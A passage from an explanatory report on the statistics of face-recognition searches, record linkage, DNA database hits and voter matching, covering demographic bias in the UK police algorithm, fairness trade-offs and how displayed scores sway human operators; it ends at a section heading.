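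Half the searches in the test were for people who were in the gallery, but in police work the share may be much lower. If one person in ten is in the gallery and the network is wrong 2.3% of the time whether or not the person is there, about 17% of its "present" verdicts are wrong. The galleries were also small, at roughly 500 to 4,500 people, all from the same population group as the probe. In a gallery of 12 million, the highest-scoring stranger may be a look-alike whose other photographs also rank high, and the test didn't measure how often that would happen. The method can't help if the top candidate has only one photograph on file.

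### Blurred and small photographs

A poor probe photo can put a stranger in first place even when the right person is in the gallery. In 2023, Bhatta and colleagues blurred mugshots in five steps and shrank them from 224 by 224 pixels to as little as 28 by 28, then searched with these copies against unaltered gallery photos. A stranger outranked the right person in more than 1% of searches for women with the strongest blur, and in over 10% at 28 by 28 pixels. The rates for men were lower.

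The paper calls this error the false positive identification rate, but it differs from the FPIR above, which covers only people who are absent from the gallery. The cause is also different. Blur and low resolution hardly changed the strangers' scores but lowered the right person's score until some stranger scored higher. In a much larger gallery, the highest-scoring stranger would start with a higher score, so the same blur would probably cause more of these errors. Grother's example of a 32 by 24 pixel image that got a high score against a stranger suggests that some algorithms make both kinds of error.

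The damage in the experiments was artificial, and the researchers had already located and aligned every face, which a real system may fail to do with a tiny image. They recommend estimating blur and resolution before deciding whether a probe is fit for a search. An automatic quality check may not be enough. *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* (Singal, 2026) reports that tests by NIST, the US Department of Homeland Security and the UN refugee agency found that poor quality scores do not always predict matching failures.

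### How accurate searches are now

In his talk on 26 June 2026, Grother said that a face search will succeed 100% of the time if the agency uses a recent leading algorithm, the person is in the gallery with a recent enough photograph, and the search image is unmanipulated and has no serious quality problems. He added caveats for twins, covered faces, deliberate attacks, population groups and the details of each application. In *Session 1 — Benchmarking and Evaluation*, a summary of the session, Liguori (2026) calls recognition approximately solved in good conditions.

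Grother placed a 2004 portrait of himself in a gallery with 12 million other people and searched for it with ten algorithms. They ranked him first, with a high score, even when the search used a 2014 photograph in full profile. Three other photographs were harder to match. With one, he did not appear among the top 50 candidates. With another, only one algorithm, a Chinese one, found him, in 15th place. With the third, he ranked first but with a weak score. The test involved only one man, but it shows that the software can now work with pictures far from passport style.

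Face recognition is still less accurate for people who were young when photographed. NIST tested an algorithm that Clearview AI submitted in 2024 on a gallery of 1.6 million people photographed on entering the country by air. In searches for people who had been young teenagers in their gallery photograph ten years earlier, the algorithm missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men. Accuracy was best for people aged 30 to 60.

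Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, ran 154,549 searches for people in a gallery of 12 million. The two best algorithms left the right person out of the top 50 in fewer than 0.1% of the searches. But for at least 5% of the images, the right person often came first with a score too weak to distinguish true matches from false ones, so an operator had to decide.

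Several developers now perform at a similar level. Singal (2026), in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*, reported in August that accuracy gaps were narrowing and that vendors were competing on scalability, profile photographs and real-world performance. Singal (2026), in *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality*, reported that the American newcomer TrueSight Laboratories was among the leaders in NIST's September 2026 results.

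### Linking two files

When an agency links two files, it searches one file for each record in the other. The number of pairs that don't match grows with the product of the file sizes, while the number of true matches can't exceed the size of the smaller file.

In the earlier worked example, two strangers had a 4 in 10 billion chance of agreeing on first name, surname and birth date. About 88% of true matches agreed on all three, and the rest contained an error or a change. Suppose 1% of the people in each file are also in the other.

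| People in each file | True matches that agree | Strangers who agree | Share of agreeing pairs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 884 | 4 | 0.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 8,845 | 400 | 4% |
| 10,000,000 | 88,445 | 40,000 | 31% |
| 100,000,000 | 884,450 | 4,000,000 | 82% |

Each time both files grow tenfold, the true matches grow tenfold and the coincidental matches grow a hundredfold. The prior odds of a match fall by a factor of ten, so a pair needs an extra 3.3 points of match weight to reach the same probability. A rule that worked well for a county can therefore fail for a country, even with the same software.

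Growth in only one file causes the same problem. If an agency checks a list of 100,000 people against a register of a million, it should expect about 40 coincidences. If it checks the same list against a register of 100 million, it should expect 4,000. If only 1,000 people on the list are really in that larger register, 82% of the agreeing pairs are wrong.

These figures are optimistic because they treat first names and surnames as independent. The tenfold correction from the earlier section would make all the coincidences ten times as common. Matching on an additional field can greatly reduce them. If both files of 100 million also held the last four digits of each person's Social Security number, those digits would match in only about one coincidence in 10,000, or about 400 of the 4 million.

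### Double voting and Crosscheck

Claims that many people vote twice often rest on pairs of vote records with the same name and birth date. McDonald and Levitt (2008), in *Seeing Double Voting*, examined such a claim about the 2004 election in New Jersey. They started from the birthday problem. In a group of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is slightly over 50%, because 23 people form 253 pairs.

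The same arithmetic applies to people who share a name. Suppose a state has 500 voters called Robert Smith, with birth dates spread evenly over 60 years. They form 124,750 pairs, and there are about 21,900 possible dates, so between five and six pairs should share a full birth date by chance. The real number would be higher because names go in and out of fashion and ages are uneven. Clerks also sometimes enter 1 January for an unknown date, which creates more false pairs. McDonald and Levitt concluded that chance could account for many of the alleged double votes.

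*One Person, One Vote* (Goel, Meredith and colleagues, 2020) extended this approach to the whole country. It estimated how many pairs of voters should share a name and birth date by chance and treated the excess as possible double votes. Its estimate for the 2012 presidential election was about one voter in 4,000, or roughly 32,000 of the 129 million people who voted. That may be too high, because an audit suggested that small errors in the electronic records, such as marking the wrong person as having voted, could account for some of the excess.

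Goel and colleagues also studied the Interstate Voter Registration Crosscheck, a programme in which Kansas compared the voter rolls of participating states by name and birth date. One suggested use of its results was to cancel the older registration whenever two registrations matched. The researchers used Social Security numbers from some of the states to work out whose registrations were in each pair. They found that the rule could impede about 300 legitimate votes for each double vote it prevented.

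Coincidences explain only part of this ratio. Many pairs belong to one person who moved to another state, registered there and voted once. The match is correct, but the conclusion that the person voted twice is wrong, and a more accurate matcher would not prevent that error. Voter citizenship checks, covered in a later section, also base accusations on matches.

### The dispute over DNA database hits

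Statisticians have argued since the 1990s about how to report a match found by searching a DNA database. In 2008 the *Los Angeles Times* described a California murder case in which police compared an old, degraded sample with a database of about 338,000 profiles and found one man who matched. The jury heard the chance that a random person would match, which was 1 in 1.1 million.

In 1996 the US National Research Council recommended multiplying the match probability by N, the number of profiles in the database. In the California case this gives 31% (the exact formula gives 26%). The statisticians David Balding and Peter Donnelly, also in 1996, argued against multiplying because the search had also excluded everyone else in the database, which makes the evidence against the matching person slightly stronger than if the police had tested only him.

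The two sides answer different questions. Multiplying by N gives the chance that a search would produce a hit even if the true source is not in the database. Balding and Donnelly ask how likely it is that the person who matched is the source.

Suppose 2 million men could have committed the murder, including the 338,000 in the database, and all were equally likely to have done it before the DNA test. If the police had tested only the suspect and he had matched, an average of about 1.8 of the other men would also match by chance, and the probability that he is the source would be 1/(1 + 1.8), or about 35%. The database search excluded the other men in it, which leaves an average of about 1.5 chance matches outside it and raises the probability to about 40%.

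The multiplied figure gives the same 40% once the chance that the source is in the database is included. That chance is 338,000 out of 2 million, or 0.17. A false hit requires the source to be absent (0.83) and somebody to match by chance (0.31), which has a probability of about 0.26. The probability that the hit is right is therefore 0.17/(0.17 + 0.26), again about 40%. A larger database raises the chance of a false hit and the chance of finding the source in the same proportion, so the database size N cancels out.

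An agency that wants to know how many false leads its searches will produce should therefore multiply the figure of 1 in 1.1 million by N, the size of the database. A jury needs the probability that a particular suspect is the right person, which also depends on the other evidence and on how many people could have committed the crime.

The cancellation works only if the people in the database are as likely as anyone else to be the source. POST reports that British police have also searched the passport database, which holds images of more than 45 million people. If the crime is a theft from a village shop, most of those people are very unlikely to be the thief, but any of them could be falsely matched. Ruling out the other people in the database also helps less in a face search than in a DNA search, because a low score may only mean that the photograph was poor.

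## Why false matches fall unevenly on population groups

Face-recognition software mistakes people for one another more often in some population groups than in others. The formula in the previous section leaves out this difference because it uses one false match rate (FMR) for everybody. It also leaves out the makeup of the gallery, although the closest wrong candidates usually share the probe's sex, age and ethnic background.

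### The make-up of the gallery

NIST has a version of the formula that covers both points. For a probe from group i, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is approximately:

FPIR_i = Σ_j FMR_ij × n_j

FMR_ij is the cross-group false match rate, the share of comparisons between someone from group i and a different person from group j that score at or above the threshold. The gallery holds n_j records from group j, and the sum runs over all groups, including the probe's own. The approximation works when the sum is well below 1.

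Suppose a gallery holds 100,000 people from two groups, A and B. The false match rate (FMR) is 1 in 10 million within each group and 1 in a billion between them. The last column is otherwise the same, but the FMR within group B is ten times higher.

| Gallery | FPIR for A | FPIR for B | FPIR for B with the higher FMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 A and 50,000 B | 0.51% | 0.51% | 5.0% |
| 90,000 A and 10,000 B | 0.90% | 0.11% | 1.0% |
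| 10,000 A and 90,000 B | 0.11% | 0.90% | 9.0% |

When a gallery contains 90,000 people from group A, software that is equally good at telling members of each group apart returns a wrong person eight times as often for A as for B. With the same gallery, software that is ten times worse at telling members of B apart has almost the same false positive identification rate (FPIR) for both groups (0.9% and 1.0%), so the fault shows only when the gallery changes.

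The FPIR is a rate per search, but the person harmed by a false match in a search of old footage is usually someone in the gallery. That person's risk depends on the same cross-group rates, multiplied by the number of searches instead of the number of records. Suppose the police run 10,000 searches for people who are not in the gallery, 2,000 of them for members of group B. With the higher FMR, each enrolled member of B has a 0.20% chance of being falsely matched, and each enrolled member of A a 0.08% chance. The make-up of the gallery doesn't affect these chances. Enrolling more members of B produces more false matches in total, but the risk to each enrolled person rises only if there are more searches for members of B or the software is worse.

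In a street check, the risk shifts to the person the officer photographs, who is there when the wrong name comes up. Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), a news report, links to South Wales Police figures for such checks in 2025. Members of ethnic minorities were 24% of the people officers chose to scan and about 7% of the population. They were scanned at roughly four times the rate of everyone else, so they would get about four times as many false matches per head even if the software performed equally well on every group and the watchlist held equal numbers of each.

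### Why the software's error rates differ

NIST notes that experts widely consider fingerprints and irises to have about the same FMR across all groups. The number of false matches then depends only on the size of the gallery and the number of searches. Faces are different because the neural network learns from photographs which differences matter, and it learns less about groups that appear less often in those photographs. It may place their faces closer together, which would make a given score weaker evidence of a match. This would fit Brown and Russell's finding that the same score can mean different match probabilities for different faces (see the section on calibration).

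The size of the gap depends on the algorithm. In NIST's results, one algorithm from the InsightFace project confuses boys and girls between 12 and 20 with each other at a significant rate, although male and female faces are normally easy to tell apart. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a post by CaraComp, which sells face comparison, cites a Federation of American Scientists figure for the top-performing system of March 2025 without naming the system. It wrongly matched West African women over 65 at 358 times its rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50.

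A ratio like that compares the worst group with one of the best, but it doesn't show how often false matches occur in either group. If the FMR for the men were one in 100 million, the rate for the women would be about one in 280,000. That rate would be acceptable for unlocking a phone but not for searching a large national gallery.

According to NIST, the search algorithms that keep the false positive identification rate constant as the gallery grows also have smaller differences between groups. An agency therefore can't assume that group differences found in a one-to-one test also apply to its search software.

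### The test of the Police National Database algorithm

The National Physical Laboratory tested the British police software for these gaps. The 401 volunteers came from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets, and stated their own ethnicity. The gallery held about 180,000 custody photographs, roughly 30,000 from each of six groups. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) comes from the 3,914 searches for volunteers who were not in the gallery.

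The table gives the FPIR by group at five thresholds. The last row gives the share of true matches the software found among volunteers who were in the gallery.

| Probe | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
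| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| True matches found, all groups | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was 0.04% for White volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. The differences between White volunteers and the other two groups are far too large to be chance, but the difference between Asian and Black volunteers could be. The FPIR also differed by age. It was 0.1% for people aged 42 or over and 5.2% for those aged 21 to 29.

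Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for White women at certain settings. This is correct at a match threshold of 0.80, but the ratio is about 12 at 0.75 and about 5 at 0.70. The hundredfold figure is also imprecise, because the standard error of the rate for White women is as large as the rate itself, as it would be if a single volunteer had produced all their false positives. The 9.9% rate for Black women is also uncertain, with a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. That is about twice what 590 unrelated searches would give, so a minority of the 60 Black women probably accounted for much of their group's false positives.

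Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed all the false positives but created a different gap between groups. The software now found 97.9% of the Asian volunteers who were in the gallery, 91.3% of the White ones and 86.9% of the Black ones. It failed to find the person in 17% of searches for Black men and 1% of searches for Asian men. A missed match deprives the police of a lead but doesn't harm the person searched for, though it can harm someone else whom the match would have cleared.

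Without a threshold, every search returns candidates, and the differences between groups nearly disappear. With equal numbers of probes from each of six groups, each group accounted for between 13% and 20% of the wrong candidates ranked first. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women accounted for 37% of them and White men for 4%.

The laboratory then gave more weight to the groups that British police arrest more often. This raised white men's share of the wrong first-place candidates from 4% to 29%, and the laboratory concluded that the make-up of the searches can have a larger effect than bias in the algorithm. That is a fair conclusion about each group's share of the wrong candidates, but it doesn't make the bias small. Black women were 1% of arrests in those figures but 9% of the wrong candidates, and Asian men were 7% of arrests but 27% of the wrong candidates. White men were 69% of arrests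 and 29% of the wrong candidates.

### From 180,000 photographs to 19 million

Wilding and Boffey report that the Police National Database holds more than 19 million custody photographs, about 106 times as many as the test gallery. POST counts over 16.5 million facial records. The balanced test gallery also differs greatly in makeup from the real one, since most people British police arrest are White men.

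NIST's formula allows a rough projection. Assume that the database has the same mix as the arrest figures, that all false matches stay within the probe's own group, and that the software makes a separate comparison with each photograph. At a threshold of 0.80, the results are:

| Probe | Photographs in the test | Photographs in the database | FPIR in the test | Projected FPIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
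| White men | 30,000 | 13.1 million | 0.0% | unknown |
| White women | 30,000 | 2.5 million | 0.1% | 8% |
| Black men | 30,000 | 1.6 million | 0.4% | 20% |
| Black women | 30,000 | 190,000 | 9.9% | 49% |
| Asian men | 30,000 | 1.4 million | 5.3% | 92% |
| Asian women | 30,000 | 130,000 | 3.0% | 12% |

None of the projected figures is very reliable, because false positives that cluster on a few people grow more slowly than the formula predicts, some false matches are between people from different groups, and the software may adjust its scores. But the order of the groups changes, and Asian men overtake Black women because the police hold so many more photographs of Asian men. The test shows very little about White men, because about 840 searches without a false positive are compatible with a true rate of up to 0.36%, and searching 438 times as many photographs could raise that to an FPIR of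 nearly 80%.

The zero false positives at a threshold of 0.90 have the same weakness. With none in 3,914 searches, the true rate could still be about 0.08%, which would become about 8% in a database 106 times as large. The true rate could be even higher because the searches came from only 401 people.

The test is good evidence that this algorithm separates some groups less well than others at the same threshold. It doesn't establish the error rate of a national search, or even which group has the highest rate. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, could measure both by searching the real database for volunteers who are not in it.

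### How police raised the threshold and lowered it again

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey obtained documents showing that the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British forces, then ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches returning a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about the loss of leads, and the council reversed the change the following month. According to its documents, the higher threshold had significantly reduced the impact of bias by race, age and gender, but had hurt "operational effectiveness".

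What the police lost depends on how many of the missing matches were correct, which can't be worked out from the two percentages alone. Suppose the police photographs were as good as the test photographs, and the higher threshold found 92% of true matches with no false ones. Then about 15 of every 100 searches were for someone in the database, and about 41 of the 56 searches that produced a possible match at the lower threshold returned only wrong people. In that case, going back to the lower threshold would have restored mostly false leads.

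But crime footage is often poor. If the higher threshold found only 35% of true matches, then 40 of every 100 searches were for somebody in the database. The lower threshold might have found 38 of them, so only 18 of the 56 searches would have returned nothing but wrong people. In that case the forces were right that the change had lost them many real leads. The police could have told the two situations apart by following up a few hundred searches and counting the confirmed identifications.

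The council's lead for the database defended the reversal in a statement published by DESIblitz, a British Asian news site. The lead said the decision "was not taken lightly" and was meant to protect the public from people who could cause harm. The council had also reissued training and guidance to users. This may change how users act on the faces the software returns, but it doesn't change which faces those are.

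Few people outside the police could object at the time. According to a government statement in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, Home Office ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024, the month of the reversal. The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025 and updated it for publication that October. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), learned of the bias only in late November 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police were using.

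### The replacement and the inspection

The Home Office told Wilding and Boffey that it had bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant bias" and expected to start using it in 2026. It chose an algorithm from the French company Idemia for a new national face-matching service.

The National Physical Laboratory counts a system as equitable if the variation between groups is not statistically significant. That result can mean that the software treats all groups alike, or that the test was too small to show a difference. With the old algorithm at a threshold of 0.85, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was 1.2% for Black women and 0.0% for White volunteers, and the laboratory judged the differences at that threshold too small to assess. A gap of that size could matter a great deal in a gallery of 19 million. Publishing a confidence interval for each group's rate would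 be more useful than reporting only whether the differences are significant.

The government also asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to find out whether the bias had affected people. According to Bot Mutiny, the inspectorate's report, published in November 2026, found that the algorithm still had a bias that made it more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Auditors also found that some users had searched with blurred pictures or pictures of several faces, which the laboratory's test didn't cover.

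According to CaraComp, the inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% (about 216,000) returned at least one possible match. The 74% may cover more databases than the earlier 56% did, so the two figures don't show that the threshold fell again, but they do suggest that the police never went back to anything like 14%. Forces did not always log their searches, so nobody can easily count the innocent people the software put forward, either by group or in total. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the Police National Database. A later section covers arrests that followed face matches elsewhere.

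The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published a week before the inspection report, says the government intends to legislate for police face recognition and set up an independent body with powers to enforce standards. Forces can also act without such a body. Essex Police paused its live cameras after it identified possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

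### Names that are hard to link

In record linkage too, the number of coincidental links within a group depends on how often two members' records agree by chance and how many pairs the members form. Names make that chance differ greatly between groups.

In the earlier example, two files list the same million people, and the software assumes that two strangers share a surname once in 1,000 pairs. Suppose 50,000 of those people belong to a group in which a few surnames are so common that strangers share one once in 10 pairs. Vietnamese and Korean surnames are this concentrated. If the software links every pair that agrees on first name, surname and birth date, it makes about 100 false links within the group and about 360 among everyone else. The group makes up 5% of the people but has over a fifth of the false links. The software would still report odds of 2,200 to 1 that each linked pair is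 a true match, when the real odds within the group are about 440 to 1.

Missed matches have different causes from false matches. Clerks spell names from other scripts in several ways, so one person may be Mohammed in one file and Muhammad in the other. Those two spellings have a Jaro–Winkler similarity of 0.85, so they count as different names under the 0.88 cut-off that Enamorado, Fifield and Imai use, although Smith and Smithson count as similar. Clerks also swap family and given names, or keep only one of two Spanish surnames. If 20% of a group's first names and 20% of its surnames are spelled differently in the two files, the three-field rule finds 63% of that group's true matches, compared with 88% for everyone else.

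Many women change their surname when they marry, and few men do. If 30% of women have a different surname in the second file, the rule finds 65% of the women. Sending doubtful pairs to a reviewer helps only if the weights are right, and here they aren't. The weights are based on data for both sexes combined, in which surnames rarely differ between true matches, so the software treats a changed surname as six times stronger evidence against a match than it is for women. A pair of women's records with the same first name and birth date but different surnames gets a match probability of about 10%, when it should get about 41%.

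Studies of real linkages find such gaps, though their size varies. *Data linkage* (Bohensky, Jolley and colleagues, 2010), a review of the research, found that the chance of linking a record often varied with age, sex, race and place of residence, but not always in the same direction. *The racial burden of voter list maintenance errors* (Huber, Meredith and colleagues, 2021) examined Wisconsin voters whom officials had flagged, by comparison with other government records, as having moved. At least 4% of those who had not answered a postcard then voted at their old address, and minority voters were twice as likely as White voters to do so. Some of them may have been flagged because a correctly matched record had a wrong or outdated address.

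Missed links also distort research. If a study links patients to a death register but misses 12% of the deaths in one group and 3% in another, the first group will appear to live longer than it does. A small labelled sample can correct the match probabilities, as it did in Dasanaike's test for names in other scripts.

### Why a calibrated score cannot also equalise the error rates

A score usually cannot have both the same meaning and the same error rates for every group. Researchers proved this around 2016 while thinking mostly of scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, but the algebra also applies to matching.

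Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, starts from a simple identity. Let p be the base rate in a group (the share of pairs that are true matches), R the share of true matches that the system flags, and P its precision. Out of all the group's pairs, a share p × R are true flags and a share (1 − p) × FMR are false ones. Precision is the true flags divided by all flags, and solving that for the FMR gives:

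FMR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − P) / P] × R

If two groups have the same precision and the same recall but different base rates, their false match rates must differ. With a precision of 90% and a recall of 99%, the false match rate is about 1 in 9,100 for a group in which one pair in 1,000 is a true match, and about 1 in 91,000 for a group in which one pair in 10,000 is.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version for the scores themselves. Write y for the average score of a group's true matches and x for the average score of its non-matches. If the scores are calibrated within the group, the average score of all its pairs equals the base rate:

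p = p × y + (1 − p) × x

Rearranged, this is x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p). If two groups have the same x and the same y, their base rates must also be the same. The only exception is a perfect system, with x = 0 and y = 1, where the left side is undefined. If the two groups had equal error rates at every threshold, they would have equal averages too. A system can still have equal error rates at one threshold by chance, but the identity above means that its precision will then differ between the groups.

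Base rates differ in practice. If police have arrested a larger share of one group, a suspect from that group is more likely to be in the gallery. But the theorem is a poor excuse for the gaps in the British test, because those gaps are differences in how well the algorithm tells people apart, and a better algorithm can shrink them. As a system approaches perfection, the false match rates that the theorem requires to differ all approach zero, even if one stays ten times the other.

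An agency can also choose what to equalize across groups by setting its threshold on either the likelihood ratio or the match probability. If likelihood ratios are correct and have the same distribution in both groups, a threshold on the ratio gives equal error rates but unequal precision. A threshold on the match probability gives every reported match the same minimum chance of being right, but error rates then differ. The probability threshold seems more useful to an operator deciding whether to act on a particular match, while a person who wants to know how likely an innocent member of their group is to be flagged needs the ratio threshold.

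### One threshold or several

A separate threshold for each group can reduce false matches while losing fewer true ones than a single higher threshold would. Suppose the British police want a false positive identification rate of no more than 0.1% for every group in the test gallery. With one threshold, they would need 0.90, because the rate for Black women is still 1.2% at 0.85. With group thresholds, they could use lower settings for the groups that already meet the target there.

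| Probe | Threshold needed | True matches found | True matches found with 0.90 for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.80 | 98.8% | 90.5% |
| White women | 0.80 | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| Black men | 0.85 | 95.3% | 83.0% |
| Asian women | 0.85 | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 0.90 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 0.90 | 90.1% | 90.1% |

No group does worse, and the average share of true matches found rises from about 92% to 97%. The real gain is probably somewhat smaller, since the thresholds were chosen and tested on the same volunteers.

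Setting a separate threshold for each group requires someone to assign each probe to a group. If an operator mistakes a Black woman in a blurred picture for a White man, the search runs at a threshold of 0.80, where the FPIR for Black women was 9.9%. People of mixed background have no obvious threshold, and the laboratory published no separate rates for the 24 volunteers it listed as mixed or other. The right thresholds would also change with the gallery, because they depend on n_j as well as on the algorithm. And police would be openly using different search rules for different races. Many of the people concerned would reject this even if it protected them, and a court might too.

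A single threshold, set high enough for the worst-affected group, avoids all of that but misses some true matches. The police chiefs ordered roughly this in 2024 and couldn't accept the loss of matches. It is still the safer choice for a system that acts without a reviewer. Where an operator reviews every candidate, the police could keep a lower threshold and show next to each score how often that score is wrong for comparable faces. But this needs calibration data for each group, and it relies on operators using the figure.

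Converting the scores before applying the threshold may be better than either. Brown and Russell's conversion doesn't require anyone to name a group, although its accuracy gains were uneven. Record linkage already uses a similar method, the term-frequency adjustment, which gives less weight to a shared surname if it is common, whatever the person's ethnicity. It doesn't help with transliterated or changed names. For those, the files need a field for former names, or the software needs a list of spellings that count as the same name.

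## How a displayed score, label or rank changes an operator's judgement

An accurate error rate beside a score helps only if the operator interprets it correctly. Operators may mistake a similarity score for the chance that two photographs show the same person, or mistake the chance that a stranger would match for the chance that the matched person is a stranger. Even operators who make neither mistake may judge the faces differently because of a displayed score, label or rank.

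### Similarity scores that look like chances

A police display such as "Match 96.03%" looks like a 96% chance of a match, but the chances for one list of candidates can't add up to more than 100%. An experiment described below gave three men "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84, which add up to 272% if read as chances (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025, *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*).

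A percentage can also conflict with the verdict next to it. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) used a program that measures the distance between two faces from 0 to 1 and reports a match at 0.40 or less. They subtracted the distance from 1 and showed participants the result as a percentage, so a pair at a distance of 0.41 would appear as 59% similar with the verdict "mismatch". Someone who read 59% as a probability would think a match more likely than not.

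It is unclear how many operators read scores this way. Both teams measured how scores changed people's answers, but neither asked participants what they thought a 98 or a 59% meant. The misreading could explain some of the results below, but none of them proves that it occurred.

### "One in a million would match"

A report that one stranger in a million would match can leave an officer believing that there is one chance in a million that the suspect is innocent. Statisticians call this mistake the transposed conditional, because it swaps the two halves of a conditional probability:

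P(match | innocent) is not P(innocent | match)

Suppose police search a gallery of a million people, and the software returns a man with a score that only one stranger in 100,000 would reach. About ten strangers in the gallery would reach it. If the person the police want is in the gallery half the time, and always reaches that score when he is, a candidate with that score is the right man about 5% of the time (0.5 out of 10.5). An operator who mistakes the 1 in 100,000 for the chance that the candidate is the wrong man would think the match is 99.999% certain.

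Thompson and Schumann (1987) named the prosecutor's fallacy in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*. An experienced deputy district attorney had argued to one of them that if 10% of people share the perpetrator's blood type, a suspect who has it is 90% likely to be guilty. By the same logic, if all lawyers and one in ten other people own a briefcase, a man with a briefcase is 90% likely to be a lawyer.

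In one experiment, 144 students read about a man in a ski mask who robs a liquor store. The police arrest someone nearby who fits the clerk's description of the robber's height, weight and clothing, and the mask and the money are in a bin close to where they caught him. Based on this evidence, the students put the chance of guilt at 25% on average. They then read that a hair from the mask was indistinguishable from the suspect's. Half of them read only that there was a 2% chance of this if he were innocent. The other half read that 2% of people have such hair, or about 20,000 people in a city of a million.

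| | "2% chance if he were innocent" | "2% of people, about 20,000 in the city" |
|---|---|---|
| Put guilt at exactly 98% | 22.2% | 4.2% |
| Did not change their first estimate | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| Average estimate after the hair evidence | 72% | 53% |

The head count cut the number of students who committed the prosecutor's fallacy from 16 in 72 to 3. It may also have led more students to what Thompson and Schumann call the defense attorney's fallacy, the opposite mistake of reasoning that the match is worth nothing because 20,000 people would match. That increase was only marginally significant.

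Neither group was close to the right answer. Applying Bayes' rule to the students' own starting estimates gives an average 93% chance of guilt. The fallacy's answer of 98% was closer to this than the 53% estimated by students who had read the head count, because the police already had good reason to suspect the man. If they had found him by searching a million people for matching hair, with no other evidence against him, the chance would have been about 1 in 20,000. The fallacy causes the largest errors in database searches, where the prior odds are low.

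In a second experiment, 73 students read about a detective who thought a suspect was 10% likely to be guilty and then learned that he had the killer's blood type, which is found in one person in 100. Each student read an argument for each fallacy. The defence argument convinced 68.5% of them and the prosecution argument 28.8%, while about one in five rejected both. On average, the students said the detective should now think the man was 28% likely to be guilty, but the correct figure was 92%. Only 3% gave the answer that follows from the prosecutor's fallacy, 99%, so how often people make the mistake varies a lot with the case and the wording.

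### What a "same" label does

Many systems give a verdict instead of a number. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave 376 volunteers in Maryland a paper test with 12 difficult pairs of faces, which they rated on a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same. One group saw only the faces. The others saw a label on each pair, "same person" or "different people", which they believed came from a computer or from another human. The researchers swapped the labels between two versions of the test, so half the labelled group saw "same" on a given pair and the other half saw "different", and the labels carried no information.

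To analyse the answers the researchers used signal detection theory, which treats a person much like a matching program. Each pair of faces produces some impression of similarity, and the person answers "same" when it exceeds a private threshold, the criterion. The theory separates how well someone tells matching from non-matching pairs (sensitivity, written d′) from how readily they answer "same" (the criterion, c):

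d′ = z(true match rate) − z(false match rate)

c = −½ × [z(true match rate) + z(false match rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. A lower c means a person is more willing to answer "same". The last column below is the likelihood ratio of a "same" answer, which is the first rate divided by the second.

| Label | Matching pairs judged "same" | Non-matching pairs judged "same" | d′ | c | Likelihood ratio of a "same" answer |
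|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 | 3.7 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 | 2.9 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 | 3.9 |

The labels moved the volunteers' criterion, but the differences in d′ were within the margin of error, so the volunteers probably looked at the faces as carefully as before. Howard and colleagues cite this as evidence against an earlier explanation that labels distract people from the faces. They describe the shift as a full step at the middle thresholds of the answer scale, for example from "not sure" to "somewhat certain" that the pair is the same person. The average answer moved only 0.39 of a step.

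It made no difference whether the volunteers believed the label came from a computer or a person, although 18% said they did not trust other people to identify someone, compared with 8% for computers.

Lowering the criterion for answering "same" after seeing a "same" label is sensible when the labels are usually right. It becomes a problem when an agency counts the operator's agreement as a second piece of evidence. A "same" answer was weaker evidence from volunteers who had seen a "same" label (a likelihood ratio of 2.9) than from volunteers who had seen no label (3.7), because the label had already influenced the answer.

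### The top of the list

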